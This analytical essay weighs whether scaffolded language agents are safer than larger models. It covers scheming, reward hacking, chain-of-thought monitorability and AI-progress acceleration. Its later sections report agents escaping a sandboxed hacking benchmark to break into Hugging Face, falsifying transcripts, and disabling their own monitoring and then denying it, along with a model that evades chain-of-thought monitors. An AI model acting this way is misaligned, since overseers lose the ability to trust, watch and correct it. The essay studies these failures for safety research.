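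A gain figure is therefore incomplete without the test, the size of the model and the number of tokens allowed on each side. For PaLM, the figure of 9 applies to a 62-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, when one side writes out its steps and the other answers directly. It doesn't show how well an ordinary model would have done with ten times as many tokens used in another way, such as taking the most common of ten direct answers.

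## Whether capability from scaffolds is safer than capability from scale

A better scaffold and a larger model can produce the same score, but they may not be equally dangerous. In 2023 Christiano argued that capability from scaffolds is safer than the same capability from a larger model. Habryka replied that developers wouldn't build agents the way the argument assumed. Habryka was mostly right about that, and Christiano was mostly right that agents would keep reasoning in text that people can read.

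### Christiano's argument

Christiano's main worry about large models is that training selects whatever internal processing scores well, and nobody can read that processing. A model might learn to behave well only while people are able to correct it, which alignment researchers call scheming or deceptive alignment. It might also learn to earn reward in ways its developers didn't intend, which is reward hacking. His case that scaffolds reduce both risks goes roughly as follows:

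1. A good scaffold makes the whole system more capable, so a system of any given capability can have a weaker model inside it.
2. The scaffold divides the work into tasks that people understand, and its parts exchange text that people can read. People can therefore tell what the system is doing and intervene at many points.
3. The model picks each action by judging what a person would rate as a good step towards the goal, so it avoids plans that people would find unacceptable. Developers also don't have to turn the goal into a measurable reward, which is what makes reward hacking possible.
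4. The chance of scheming grows with the complexity of the model that training optimises as a single unit. Several weaker models, joined by interfaces that people designed, leave less room for it.

If someone asks AutoGPT to find cheap flour for a bakery, GPT-4 is unlikely to suggest breaking into a supplier's computer to see its price list, because people who write about buying flour rarely suggest that. A model trained by reinforcement learning to find the lowest price might learn to do it if break-ins earned a higher reward during training.

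A scaffold can substitute for a larger model on some tasks, as the best of Qian and colleagues' AI-written scaffolds did for GPT-5.4-mini. Some of that gain came from rules written in code, which supports Christiano's argument because code is much easier to inspect than a network's parameters.

The argument is about AI systems that act against their users' wishes, and mostly doesn't apply to misuse. A user who wants to steal passwords would rate harmful steps highly, and a scaffold that makes a small model more capable helps this user too.

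### From a 10% risk to 0.05%

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made a stronger version of the argument and quantified it in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. They were writing about agents like AutoGPT and Voyager, which store their goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences.

In one of their examples, researchers rewarded a reinforcement-learning agent for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. A language agent could be told to win the race, so it would have no reason to circle. Another agent, trained to open chests in a place with few keys, kept collecting keys even when it had far more than it needed. A language agent would understand that keys are only useful for opening chests. Since its plans are in English, people or weaker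 AI systems could also check them for attempts to gain power.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from an estimate by Joseph Carlsmith, who had divided the risk of losing control of human-level AI into steps. Each probability in the table is conditional on the steps above it having happened.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate | With large reductions | With modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build than ones that do | 40% | 4% | 20% |
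| Some systems meet situations that lead them to seek power | 65% | 32.5% | 49% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 4% | 20% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All of these | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

They conclude overall that language agents cut the risk about tenfold. The two worked examples give reductions of about 200-fold and fivefold, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a "very substantial" reduction.

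Multiplying the reductions also treats them as more independent than they are. People can detect power-seeking, and can trust an agent to pursue the goal they typed in, only if the written goals and plans determine what the agent does. If the text is a poor guide to the agent's behaviour, most of the benefit disappears at once. The estimates also assume that developers will choose this design. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected them to, partly because customers and governments prefer systems that can explain themselves, but acknowledged that reinforcement learning would attract investment if it worked better.

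They also thought the model inside an agent was unlikely to pursue goals of its own. They argued that it wouldn't know its outputs controlled an agent, and that because its parameters would stay fixed while the agent ran, it could carry out a long plan only by writing notes that people could read. That was a fair description of GPT-4 inside AutoGPT, but not of the models of 2026, which developers train to act as agents on long tasks.

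### Agency from a scaffold and agency from training

A related argument from the same period depends on where an agent's goal-seeking comes from. A model might imitate a goal-seeking person from its training text, which seems a minor concern because such imitations are unlikely to be very competent. Training might select for goal-seeking because it raises scores, in which case nobody knows exactly what the goals are. Or a scaffold might supply a written goal and prompt the model for plans. People can then read the system's deliberate reasoning and edit its goals.

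The advice was to train models to give honest and helpful answers to limited questions, and to leave the pursuit of larger goals to the scaffold. Developers should avoid training a model on the results it achieves in the outside world. They should also be careful about automatically searching for the scaffold that scores highest on one kind of task, since this could select for hidden goals too.

This version came with a warning that mixing the two designs makes a readable scaffold less trustworthy, because a model that learned goal-seeking in training may have reasons to misrepresent its thinking. Developers went on to build almost exactly this mixture. They train models with reinforcement learning on long tasks and then run them in scaffolds with to-do lists and written plans.

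### Habryka's objections

Habryka agreed with Christiano that people should share information about what models can do, but rejected the claim that better agents would be good for safety.

He didn't think existing agents fitted Christiano's description, because dividing up tasks had seldom helped so far. He also didn't think that models trained with human feedback simply did what a person would rate highly, because they seemed to pursue a complicated mixture of aims that included flattering the user. Christiano replied that such models acted intelligently in the world only by combining what a person would do with what a person would rate highly.

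Habryka objected mainly because he expected developers to train agents end to end, on whole tasks. He considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop, because the resulting agents would be hard to audit or align. He also expected written reasoning to become less faithful as models improved, and unwritten reasoning to replace it.

Christiano partly agreed about faithfulness. As models improve, they can answer questions of a given difficulty without writing out steps, so any steps they write matter less. But he expected people to give models harder questions, where writing out steps would help more than ever. He was willing to bet on this, and both men made predictions specific enough to check.

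| Prediction | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Christiano: written reasoning and tools will gain an increasing lead over immediate answers | Correct for written reasoning. It added 39 points for PaLM on GSM8K in 2022, and 70 and 76 points for two much smaller models in 2026 |
| Christiano: end-to-end training will make at most a marginal difference, probably smaller than RLHF | Wrong |
| Christiano: models trained this way will still use reasoning steps that look human, and tools made for people | Mostly correct |
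| Christiano: a 50% chance that splitting a task among calls that see only part of it helps as much as chain of thought | Unclear. Planning scaffolds added up to 28 points on GAIA with the models' reasoning off, but METR found no gain from elaborate scaffolds in coding |
| Habryka: developers will train agents end to end, with large effects | Correct |
| Habryka: written reasoning will become less faithful, and unwritten reasoning will take over | Partly correct so far |

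Christiano's mistake about end-to-end training matters most for his safety argument. He believed models used chains of thought almost entirely because they were copying people, but reinforcement learning later taught R1-Zero to check its own work and taught agents to recover from mistakes.

His safety argument compared building a better scaffold with training a larger model as ways to make a system more capable. Much of the progress in agents since then has come instead from training on the results of actions, the kind of optimisation he had said scaffolds would let developers avoid.

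### Whether written reasoning reflects the real reasons

Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer, and monitorable if a person or program reading it can detect misbehaviour. Reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful, since a chain of thought may leave out much of what led to the answer and still include the plan to cheat.

In an early test of faithfulness, Turpin and colleagues (2023) added a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini weren't very worried by this, because they thought nobody would give an agent a biased prompt and because they couldn't reproduce the effect with GPT-4. The first reason is weak, since an agent's prompt fills up with web pages, tool outputs and messages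 from other agents, any of which can push it towards a conclusion.

Another kind of test changes the written reasoning and checks whether the final answer changes too. If it rarely does, the text probably had little effect on the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that most such tests use simple questions, which a model may be able to answer without writing out any reasoning. A model that can multiply 24 by 5 in a single pass may write out the steps only because worked answers usually include them. An unfaithful explanation of an easy answer is therefore weak evidence of what the model would write during a long and difficult task.

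Korbak and colleagues, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations, gave two reasons why reading a model's reasoning might catch misbehaviour. The first is that a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory on tasks that need enough sequential steps, and the most severe harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack, probably need many. The second is that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't have to, though developers can rely on this tendency much less than on the need for working memory.

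They also argued that reasoning models may be more candid than models that have only been prompted to reason. Chat training rewards text that looks helpful and harmless, which also shapes the chain of thought a chat model writes when prompted. Basic reasoning training rewards only the final answer, so nothing pushes the model to make its reasoning look good, and models have written things like "Let's hack" before cheating. Outcome-based training weakens Christiano's case because it rewards models for results, but it can also make it easier to see what they are doing.

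The same paper called this advantage fragile. Longer reinforcement learning could move the written reasoning away from ordinary language, as began to happen when R1-Zero mixed English with Chinese. Rewarding reasoning for its appearance could teach models to write harmless-looking text without changing what they do. Newer network designs might let models reason at length without writing. Where a task doesn't need written reasoning, a harmless chain of thought is poor evidence that the model is safe.

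People disagreed about how much a model could do without writing out its reasoning. In one forum discussion, a participant estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI could automate research and development while remaining unable to plan strategically within a single pass through the network. If that happened, most stories about scheming wouldn't apply, because the model would have to write its schemes down. Another participant thought the chance was much higher, since transformers were so poor at combining facts without written steps. A third thought the dependence on written language was temporary, as researchers were already working on designs that didn't need it.

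### Harder to read in 2026

The measurements were encouraging until the middle of 2026. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In a later article, published before GPT-6 Astra was released, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

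This run of good results ended with Astra, which is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor of two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to write anything incriminating there. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. The decline in monitorability holds across most output lengths, according to the card as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

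Astra's design may also weaken the claim that long reasoning must appear in writing. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, running some of its layers repeatedly. If a 64-layer model ran half of its layers four times, the chain of processing behind each token would grow from 64 layers to 160, none of it written down. Some designs may also pass unwritten results from one token to the next, so limiting the loops per token wouldn't limit the total hidden reasoning. Fortune also reported that safety experts were alarmed, and that developers are drawn to the method because it saves computing power. Nobody has shown how much of Astra's decline in monitorability is due to the design and how much to the model's greater ability.

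However, Astra also seems to misbehave less. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But if the system that raised the flags relied on the models' reasoning, some of the difference could be because Astra's reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI adds that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, which limits what the results show about behaviour outside tests.

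### Agents that recognised the line and crossed it

Christiano's claim that agents avoid steps people would reject had its most severe test in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit flaws in software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents that should have worked in isolation began to communicate, gained access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems.

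OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, though neither the agents nor OpenAI had been told the tasks were impossible. OpenAI says the agents mainly wanted to look up solutions. The outside investigators think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scoring worked, since they already had a way to produce the answers. Either way, this was reward hacking, and it gained the agents nothing because the scoring program didn't make the check they were trying to get past.

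The agents could often predict, as Christiano had expected, that people would object to their actions, but many of them went ahead anyway. One wrote that an attack on an outside company was "arguably unauthorized", then carried on because of its goal. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's computers until a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the hesitating agent treated as permission. Some agents refused to take part, and one described the others' conduct as "clearly unethical".

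A likely reason is how OpenAI trained them. The company found that complicated attempts to cheat became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them. That model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so size alone doesn't explain why it led the attack. OpenAI's report explains reward hacking with the same boat game that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss, but these agents had received their tasks in plain language, which was supposed to prevent reward hacking.

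The conditions were unusual in that the agents' assigned work was hacking, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards, and the agents that drove the attack used extreme amounts of reasoning. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, most of which never appeared on the message board. About 500 used the board without joining the attack, but many of these were no longer active when it took place, so they didn't all refuse to join.

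Other cases show that the problem also occurs outside this test and at more than one company. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, most of them probably from real use. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its models and three from OpenAI. The list leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) describes six more reports that OpenAI published in September, the first under a new disclosure policy. In one of them, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient". OpenAI published four more in October. According to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), it rated two as critical but didn't find or disclose them until months after they happened. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026)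 covers agents that weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One of the agents then denied doing so.

These reports can't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs without an incident. Companies also differ in what they disclose. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said the field had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. But the cases do refute the general claim that language-model agents won't pursue a plan that people would find unacceptable. They don't refute the narrower claim about agents whose models learned only to imitate people and satisfy human judges, because developers no longer build leading agents that way.

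### Readable text that nobody read in time

The investigators could reconstruct much of the July attack because the agents had written so much down. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' private reasoning as well as the messages. Long and difficult misbehaviour did appear in text, as Korbak and colleagues had predicted. However, agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators checked.

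But readable text prevents harm only if someone reads it in time and acts on it. OpenAI wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests. A team at the company had noticed agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

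The incident also led to the best evidence that scaffolds can make a model safer, although not in the way Christiano described. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it during ExploitGym tasks. Running a model with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The test is OpenAI's own, and a scaffold offers no protection once someone removes it. Still, the choice of scaffold can evidently make a large difference to safety without making the model weaker.

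### Safer at equal capability, or safer to speed up

Christiano compares two equally capable systems. Whether anyone should hurry to improve scaffolds is a different question, because better scaffolds also change when a given capability arrives.

Suppose a scaffold is worth a tenfold increase in training compute. A developer could then match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP by putting one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in the scaffold. If the developer stops there, the system contains a weaker model, and Christiano's reasons for thinking it safer apply. But the developer can also put the 10²⁷ model in the scaffold, which makes a system more capable than either of the others, with a model inside it as strong as the 10²⁷ model alone.

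Scaffolds also bring capabilities forward. The training compute of frontier models grows about fivefold a year, so a gain equivalent to ten times the training compute equals about 1.4 years of growth (log 10 / log 5). If nothing else changed, the scaffold would make each level of capability arrive about 17 months earlier. The system would be somewhat safer, but safety researchers and governments would have that much less time to prepare for it.

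Christiano was confident that relying more on scaffolded agents is safer at a fixed level of capability, but he only tentatively guessed that improving them faster would be good overall. He expected better agents to attract more investment in AI, leaving less time to respond to the risks. But he also thought that finding easy improvements early would leave fewer to find later, when progress might be more dangerous. Even so, he strongly discouraged people from working on agents as a way to improve safety, because ordinary developers would make those improvements anyway. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, recommended putting resources into language agents for the sake of safety.

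The events of 2026 weaken that recommendation more than they weaken Christiano's cautious position. Speeding up scaffolds helps safety only if developers also keep what made scaffolded agents look safe: weak models, readable reasoning and no training on outcomes. Developers have instead put their strongest models in scaffolds and trained them on outcomes. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected customers' preference for explainable systems to keep developers on the safer design, but Fortune's account of Astra suggests that customers' concern about cost can work against this. Many businesses were complaining about the cost of the best models, and running layers repeatedly made a model cheaper to use while leaving part of its reasoning unwritten.

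## Whether these ideas would soon have been found anyway

People could use Christiano's point that ordinary developers would improve agents anyway to excuse publishing almost anything, so it matters how soon those developers would have made the same improvements. Counterfactual acceleration is how much earlier an advance arrives because of one person or group. If one team finds a technique in January and the next team would have found it in April, the first team's counterfactual acceleration is three months, however large the gain from the technique.

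### Estimating a delay that nobody observed

Once one team publishes an idea, nobody else needs to look for it, so the date when another team would have found it is usually a guess. Independent discoveries are the best evidence. If four people find the same idea at random times within two months, without knowing of one another, the average gap between discoveries is about two weeks. Without the first person, the idea would have been found roughly two weeks later.

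The time an idea took to appear after models became good enough also helps in estimating how soon someone else would have found it. If the chance of discovery is the same every month, an idea that took eighteen months to appear would probably have taken someone else about eighteen more. But the number of people working with language models has grown quickly, so the extra delay would probably have been shorter.

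How soon others would have found a technique also depends on whether it works on small models. If it does, any university group or hobbyist might find it. If it needs the largest models, few people can discover it, but nobody can benefit from it long before such models exist.

The last column of this table is a rough judgement based on the others.

| Technique | Independent discoveries | Delay after models became able | Works on small models? | Likely wait for the next discoverer |
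|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Several within two months of GPT-3's announcement | At most two months to the first discoveries, then about 18 to a well-known measurement | Not in 2022, unless developers trained the model on written reasoning | Days or weeks for the idea, perhaps months for a convincing test |
| RLHF for general-purpose models | Others used human feedback for translation, dialogue and stories, but one circle of researchers led the work on general-purpose models | Less than two years from GPT-3 to InstructGPT | Yes, at 1.3 billion parameters | Disputed, but months is plausible |
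| Agent loops | WebGPT in 2021, LangChain in 2022, and AutoGPT and BabyAGI three days apart in 2023 | None, since the loops came before models that could use them well | They barely worked with GPT-4 | Days or weeks |
| Reasoning training | *STaR* in 2022, and R1 four months after o1 | Unclear, but 30 months passed between *STaR* and o1 | Yes in later experiments, with suitable pretraining data | Probably months |

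Reasoning models are the hardest case to judge. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute. But o1 had already shown that the method worked, and without that knowledge DeepSeek might have taken longer or put its effort elsewhere. The idea of rewarding a model for correct answers had been public since 2022, so OpenAI's main contribution was probably to show how much this method could achieve with enough compute.

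These estimates also apply to one discoverer at a time. Suppose three groups would find a technique in January, in February and in the following January. The first group brings the technique forward by only a month, but if the first two held back, it would arrive a year later. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* makes a similar point, that small accelerations add up if every alignment researcher assumes someone else would have done the work. This matters most for RLHF, because Habryka thought the most likely successors to OpenAI's team came from the same circle.

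### Advances that need large models

If the most valuable ideas show their benefit only in large models, progress depends mainly on who has the compute. In 2022, chain-of-thought prompting showed its benefit only in large models, and researchers have asked whether the same is true of advances in pretraining.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues trained small language models for 50,000 steps each, with and without several well-known changes to the network. They calculated each change's compute-equivalent gain by comparing how many steps the two versions needed to predict text equally well.

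| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization, which keeps the network's internal numbers in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, a way of encoding word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, in which each token draws on only some of the earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

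Sanderson and colleagues call the changes in the first three rows compute-independent, because they helped at both model sizes, and those in the last two compute-dependent, because they did less harm in the larger model. The evidence for this division is weak. The combined gain from the compute-independent changes fell by almost half when the model roughly doubled in size, and neither compute-dependent change had a gain above 1 at either size. The gain reported for sparse attention in the larger model also seems to be wrong. The network with sparse attention predicted text better than the unchanged network, so by the paper's own definition the gain should be at least 1.

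Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an article about this work for Epoch AI's newsletter, relied more on the history of the field. He argued that the largest advances, above all the transformer, needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic on LessWrong replied that the article's three largest examples all first appeared in tiny experiments that used about 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly an hour on one modern GPU and ten million times less than a frontier training run. The critic thought an advance can help most at large scale and still be easy to find, if careful small experiments predict the gain.

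Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give better evidence that some gains grow with scale in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and about 29 times less to reach a higher one. When they extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the switch to transformers and a better balance between parameters and training data made up 88% of the gain they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI finds the general argument plausible but notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude.

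None of these experiments tested the techniques in the first table. Josephson left out chain of thought and RLHF, and Gundlach and colleagues left out scaffolds and reinforcement learning. Still, the results suggest checking whether a technique's benefit depends on training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, finding an idea early doesn't speed up progress until that compute is available. Chain-of-thought prompting before GPT-3 comes close to this. RLHF and reasoning training don't, since both have worked on models with around a billion parameters.

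### A day now for half a day later

Work that produces capabilities much sooner than they would otherwise have come might still do little harm if it slows progress later. Christiano argued in 2023 that work on agents would probably have this effect. If developers were spending billions of dollars on larger models and only millions on agents, a small investment could improve agents a great deal. The longer that remained true, the larger the overhang of easy improvements would grow, and the faster developers would make them once they noticed. Making some of them early would leave fewer to be made quickly later.

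He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would return about half a day later, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 days reasonable. He also thought that a later day would be worth about twice as much. Safety researchers would have more dangerous systems to study by then, and governments respond mainly to what AI can already do. If r is the number of days returned and v is the value of a later day compared with a day now, then

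net effect = r × v − 1

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, the effect, measured in present-day days, is zero. Other values in his range give very different answers.

| Days returned later (r) | Later day worth the same (v = 1) | Worth twice as much (v = 2) | Worth four times as much (v = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

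A later day has to be worth 1/r present days to break even. Both inputs are guesses, so the calculation is more useful for identifying what people need to find out than for judging whether acceleration is good. Christiano's case also rested on his view that agents were a safer way to build capable systems.

He added that r must average zero over all kinds of progress, because speeding up everything by a day brings the end point a day closer. It is positive for neglected work and negative for work that already gets heavy investment. His estimate is therefore hard to apply to 2026, when developers spend heavily on agents and the reinforcement learning behind them. By his reasoning, r should have fallen, perhaps below zero. If r is negative, the extra value of later days makes acceleration worse.

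A commenter from the research group AI Impacts described unpublished work on past advances in AI and other technologies that gives some evidence about r. In that work, large advances seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards, which would put r near zero and make the net effect a loss of about a full day. The commenter called the work very preliminary, with a small dataset and no rigorous statistics.

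Christiano and Conjecture disagreed less about whether faster AI progress was harmful in general than this dispute suggests. Christiano thought the world would have been better off if someone had built GPT-3 in 2010, but that faster progress had probably become harmful on balance around the time GPT-3 appeared. Conjecture thought this change came at about GPT-2. Both therefore thought that speeding up AI in general was probably bad by 2023, but they disagreed about how bad.

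### Whether early gains compound

In its post, Conjecture rejects the idea that closing an overhang is a way to slow down. It argues that closing one means discovering capabilities sooner, and that nobody can say in advance which capabilities are safe in which models. A technique that is harmless with one model will also be available for the next. Conjecture adds that early gains compound, and illustrates this with a graph in which a small early rise in an exponential curve leads to dangerous AI much sooner.

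Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, replied that compounding does not increase the time saved when progress is exponential. Suppose capability doubles every d years and a discovery multiplies it by m. Every later milestone then arrives d × log₂ m years earlier. If capability doubles every year, a 10% improvement brings each milestone forward by about 50 days, whether the milestone was two years away or twenty. The capability gap between the paths with and without the discovery keeps widening, but the time gap remains the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same improvement. Shah pointed out that the "small" rise in the graph amounted to a third to a half of the time remaining.

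Conjecture replied that if a discovery attracts $2 billion of investment and this grows by 20% a year, it will be far more than $2 billion after ten years (about $12.4 billion). This doesn't refute Shah's point. If total investment would otherwise be $100 billion and also grows by 20% a year, the extra $2 billion puts total investment about 40 days ahead of schedule, and it is still about 40 days ahead ten years later. Shah also asked why the discovery should be worth the same amount no matter when someone makes it.

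Shah's result holds for any curve, exponential or not, on which the speed of progress depends only on how capable AI already is. A sudden gain then moves the field further along the same path, and every later milestone arrives earlier by the same amount of time. An early gain can bring later milestones forward by more than that only if it also changes something else, such as how many people and how much money enter the field. ChatGPT plausibly did, which is why Habryka counted its effect in dollars of new investment. The gain brings them forward by less only if some other input keeps growing at its own pace, as Christiano expects of chip production and the training of new researchers. In Christiano's calculation, r is zero on Shah's exponential path, negative if an early gain permanently attracts more investment, and positive if slower inputs hold progress back.

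Conjecture conceded that someone with perfect information could see how large an early intervention was. But it argued that nobody has such information and that capabilities research brings money and prestige, so anyone who wants to accelerate AI should have to meet a very high standard of proof. Shah replied that many alignment researchers face the opposite pressures, including discomfort about contributing to a catastrophe and the disapproval of their peers. Uncertainty about r doesn't show whether acceleration is good or bad, since r could be higher or lower than anyone thinks. It is a reason for caution only if a mistake in one direction would be much worse, or much harder to undo, than a mistake in the other. Caution seems reasonable for a published technique, because nobody can take it back.

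Another commenter tried to estimate how much this should affect the choice of safety projects. Suppose safety researchers make up 1–10% of AI researchers, and each speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as someone working on capabilities directly. Suppose too that a month of faster capabilities does ten times as much harm as a month of faster safety research does good. The harm is then 1–10% of the benefit: (0.01 to 0.1) × 0.1 × 10. If safety researchers advanced capabilities as much as everyone else, it would be 10–100%. The commenter thought that many people in the safety community believed something closer to the second case. Individual projects can also differ greatly from the average, and RLHF surely did far more for capabilities than most safety research.

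### What ARC Evals withheld in 2023

ARC Evals, now METR, had tested GPT-4 as an agent and had to make such a judgement about its own work. Its 2023 report left out complete transcripts of its agents' runs and its more detailed accounts of what the agents did well and badly. The report gave results as the number of agents that completed each task, which also made it harder to compare models. ARC Evals offered to consider requests for more access from safety researchers and planned to share some of the unpublished material with AI companies and policymakers.

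ARC Evals' best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall and done little to advance dangerous capabilities. Christiano had argued this to the group more confidently, writing that developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions and that governments act on evidence of what models can do. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harms of acceleration.

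The group held back because some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns, there had been little public discussion, and its analysis was at an early stage. It also knew from AutoGPT that the risk was real, though it thought a similar project would probably have appeared soon anyway.

One reader proposed that if people are about to try something with a new model anyway, it is better for evaluators to try it first under controlled conditions. Building a better agent than users would have built is much harder to justify. The proposal is hard to apply because evaluators can't know beforehand what users will try.

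A brief description in the system card was enough to inspire AutoGPT, which also suggests that withholding details has limited value. That description was already public by the time ARC Evals decided what to leave out.

### Whether an overhang remains

The argument resumed in 2025, when Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture published *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*. He pointed out that people discovered most of GPT-3's known capabilities only after OpenAI released it. Companies now move on to the next model before they have learned what the current one can do, so he expects today's models to have untapped abilities too. If they do, by the time evaluators find that a model has reached a safety limit, the model could already have passed it.

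One commenter replied that the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out much of the ability that is easy to elicit. Models might still do badly on messy tasks because nobody has elicited their full ability, so the commenter suggested setting an upper limit on the remaining gap by assuming that they could do as well on those tasks as on the ones developers train them for. Using far more inference compute might also preview what models would do 6 to 12 months later, at a much higher cost. Another reader objected that elicitation methods may gradually stop working on more advanced systems, in ways that evaluators wouldn't notice.

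Others discussed whether better scaffolds could get much more out of existing models. METR had put a lot of work into scaffolds for its own tasks, and by its own tests these scaffolds beat many commercial ones of the time. Yet a commenter observed that this work had produced a smaller gain than waiting six months for developers to improve their post-training. At the 2026 rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, models' time horizon roughly triples in six months. A scaffold that makes the horizon 1.5 times as long brings each milestone forward by only about two months. The commenter was more worried about an overhang in post-training, since reasoning models had shown that one existed.

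Alfour's critics asked him to name tasks that current models fail but could do with better elicitation. He answered that people would know much more about using these models in three years, even if nobody could give examples yet. People did learn much more about using GPT-3 over time, but his claim is hard to test without examples. Another participant asked a more useful question, whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match the newest ones if given the best elicitation now available. On ARC-AGI-3, better elicitation did not close a four-month gap between models, since GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard scaffold easily beat GPT-5.6 Sol in the adapted one.

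The best recent evidence for an overhang comes from very large programming jobs. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from 2026, describes AI systems doing what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work in a moderately sophisticated scaffold, with an hour or two of written guidance from a person. A model can write its own tests for such jobs and keep improving the program until it passes, so single mistakes seldom ruin the result. The article estimates that time horizons on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas are about 20 times as long as on METR's standard tasks, and attributes most of that difference to the tasks themselves. But it concludes that the scaffolding overhang on very large tasks is bigger than its author had thought, and that fairly simple improvements would make models much more useful than they were in the scaffolds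 then in wide use.

Someone would probably have found those improvements soon, because programming tools earn AI companies a lot of money. Other work gets less attention. Anthropic let a model run a small shop and blamed many of the model's mistakes on the lack of better tools and more careful prompts. A participant in the 2025 discussion guessed that people had put at least ten times as many hours into Claude Code as into the scaffolds for such experiments. If a large overhang remains, it is more likely to be in areas like these, where few people are looking and an improvement that one person misses could go unfound for a long time.
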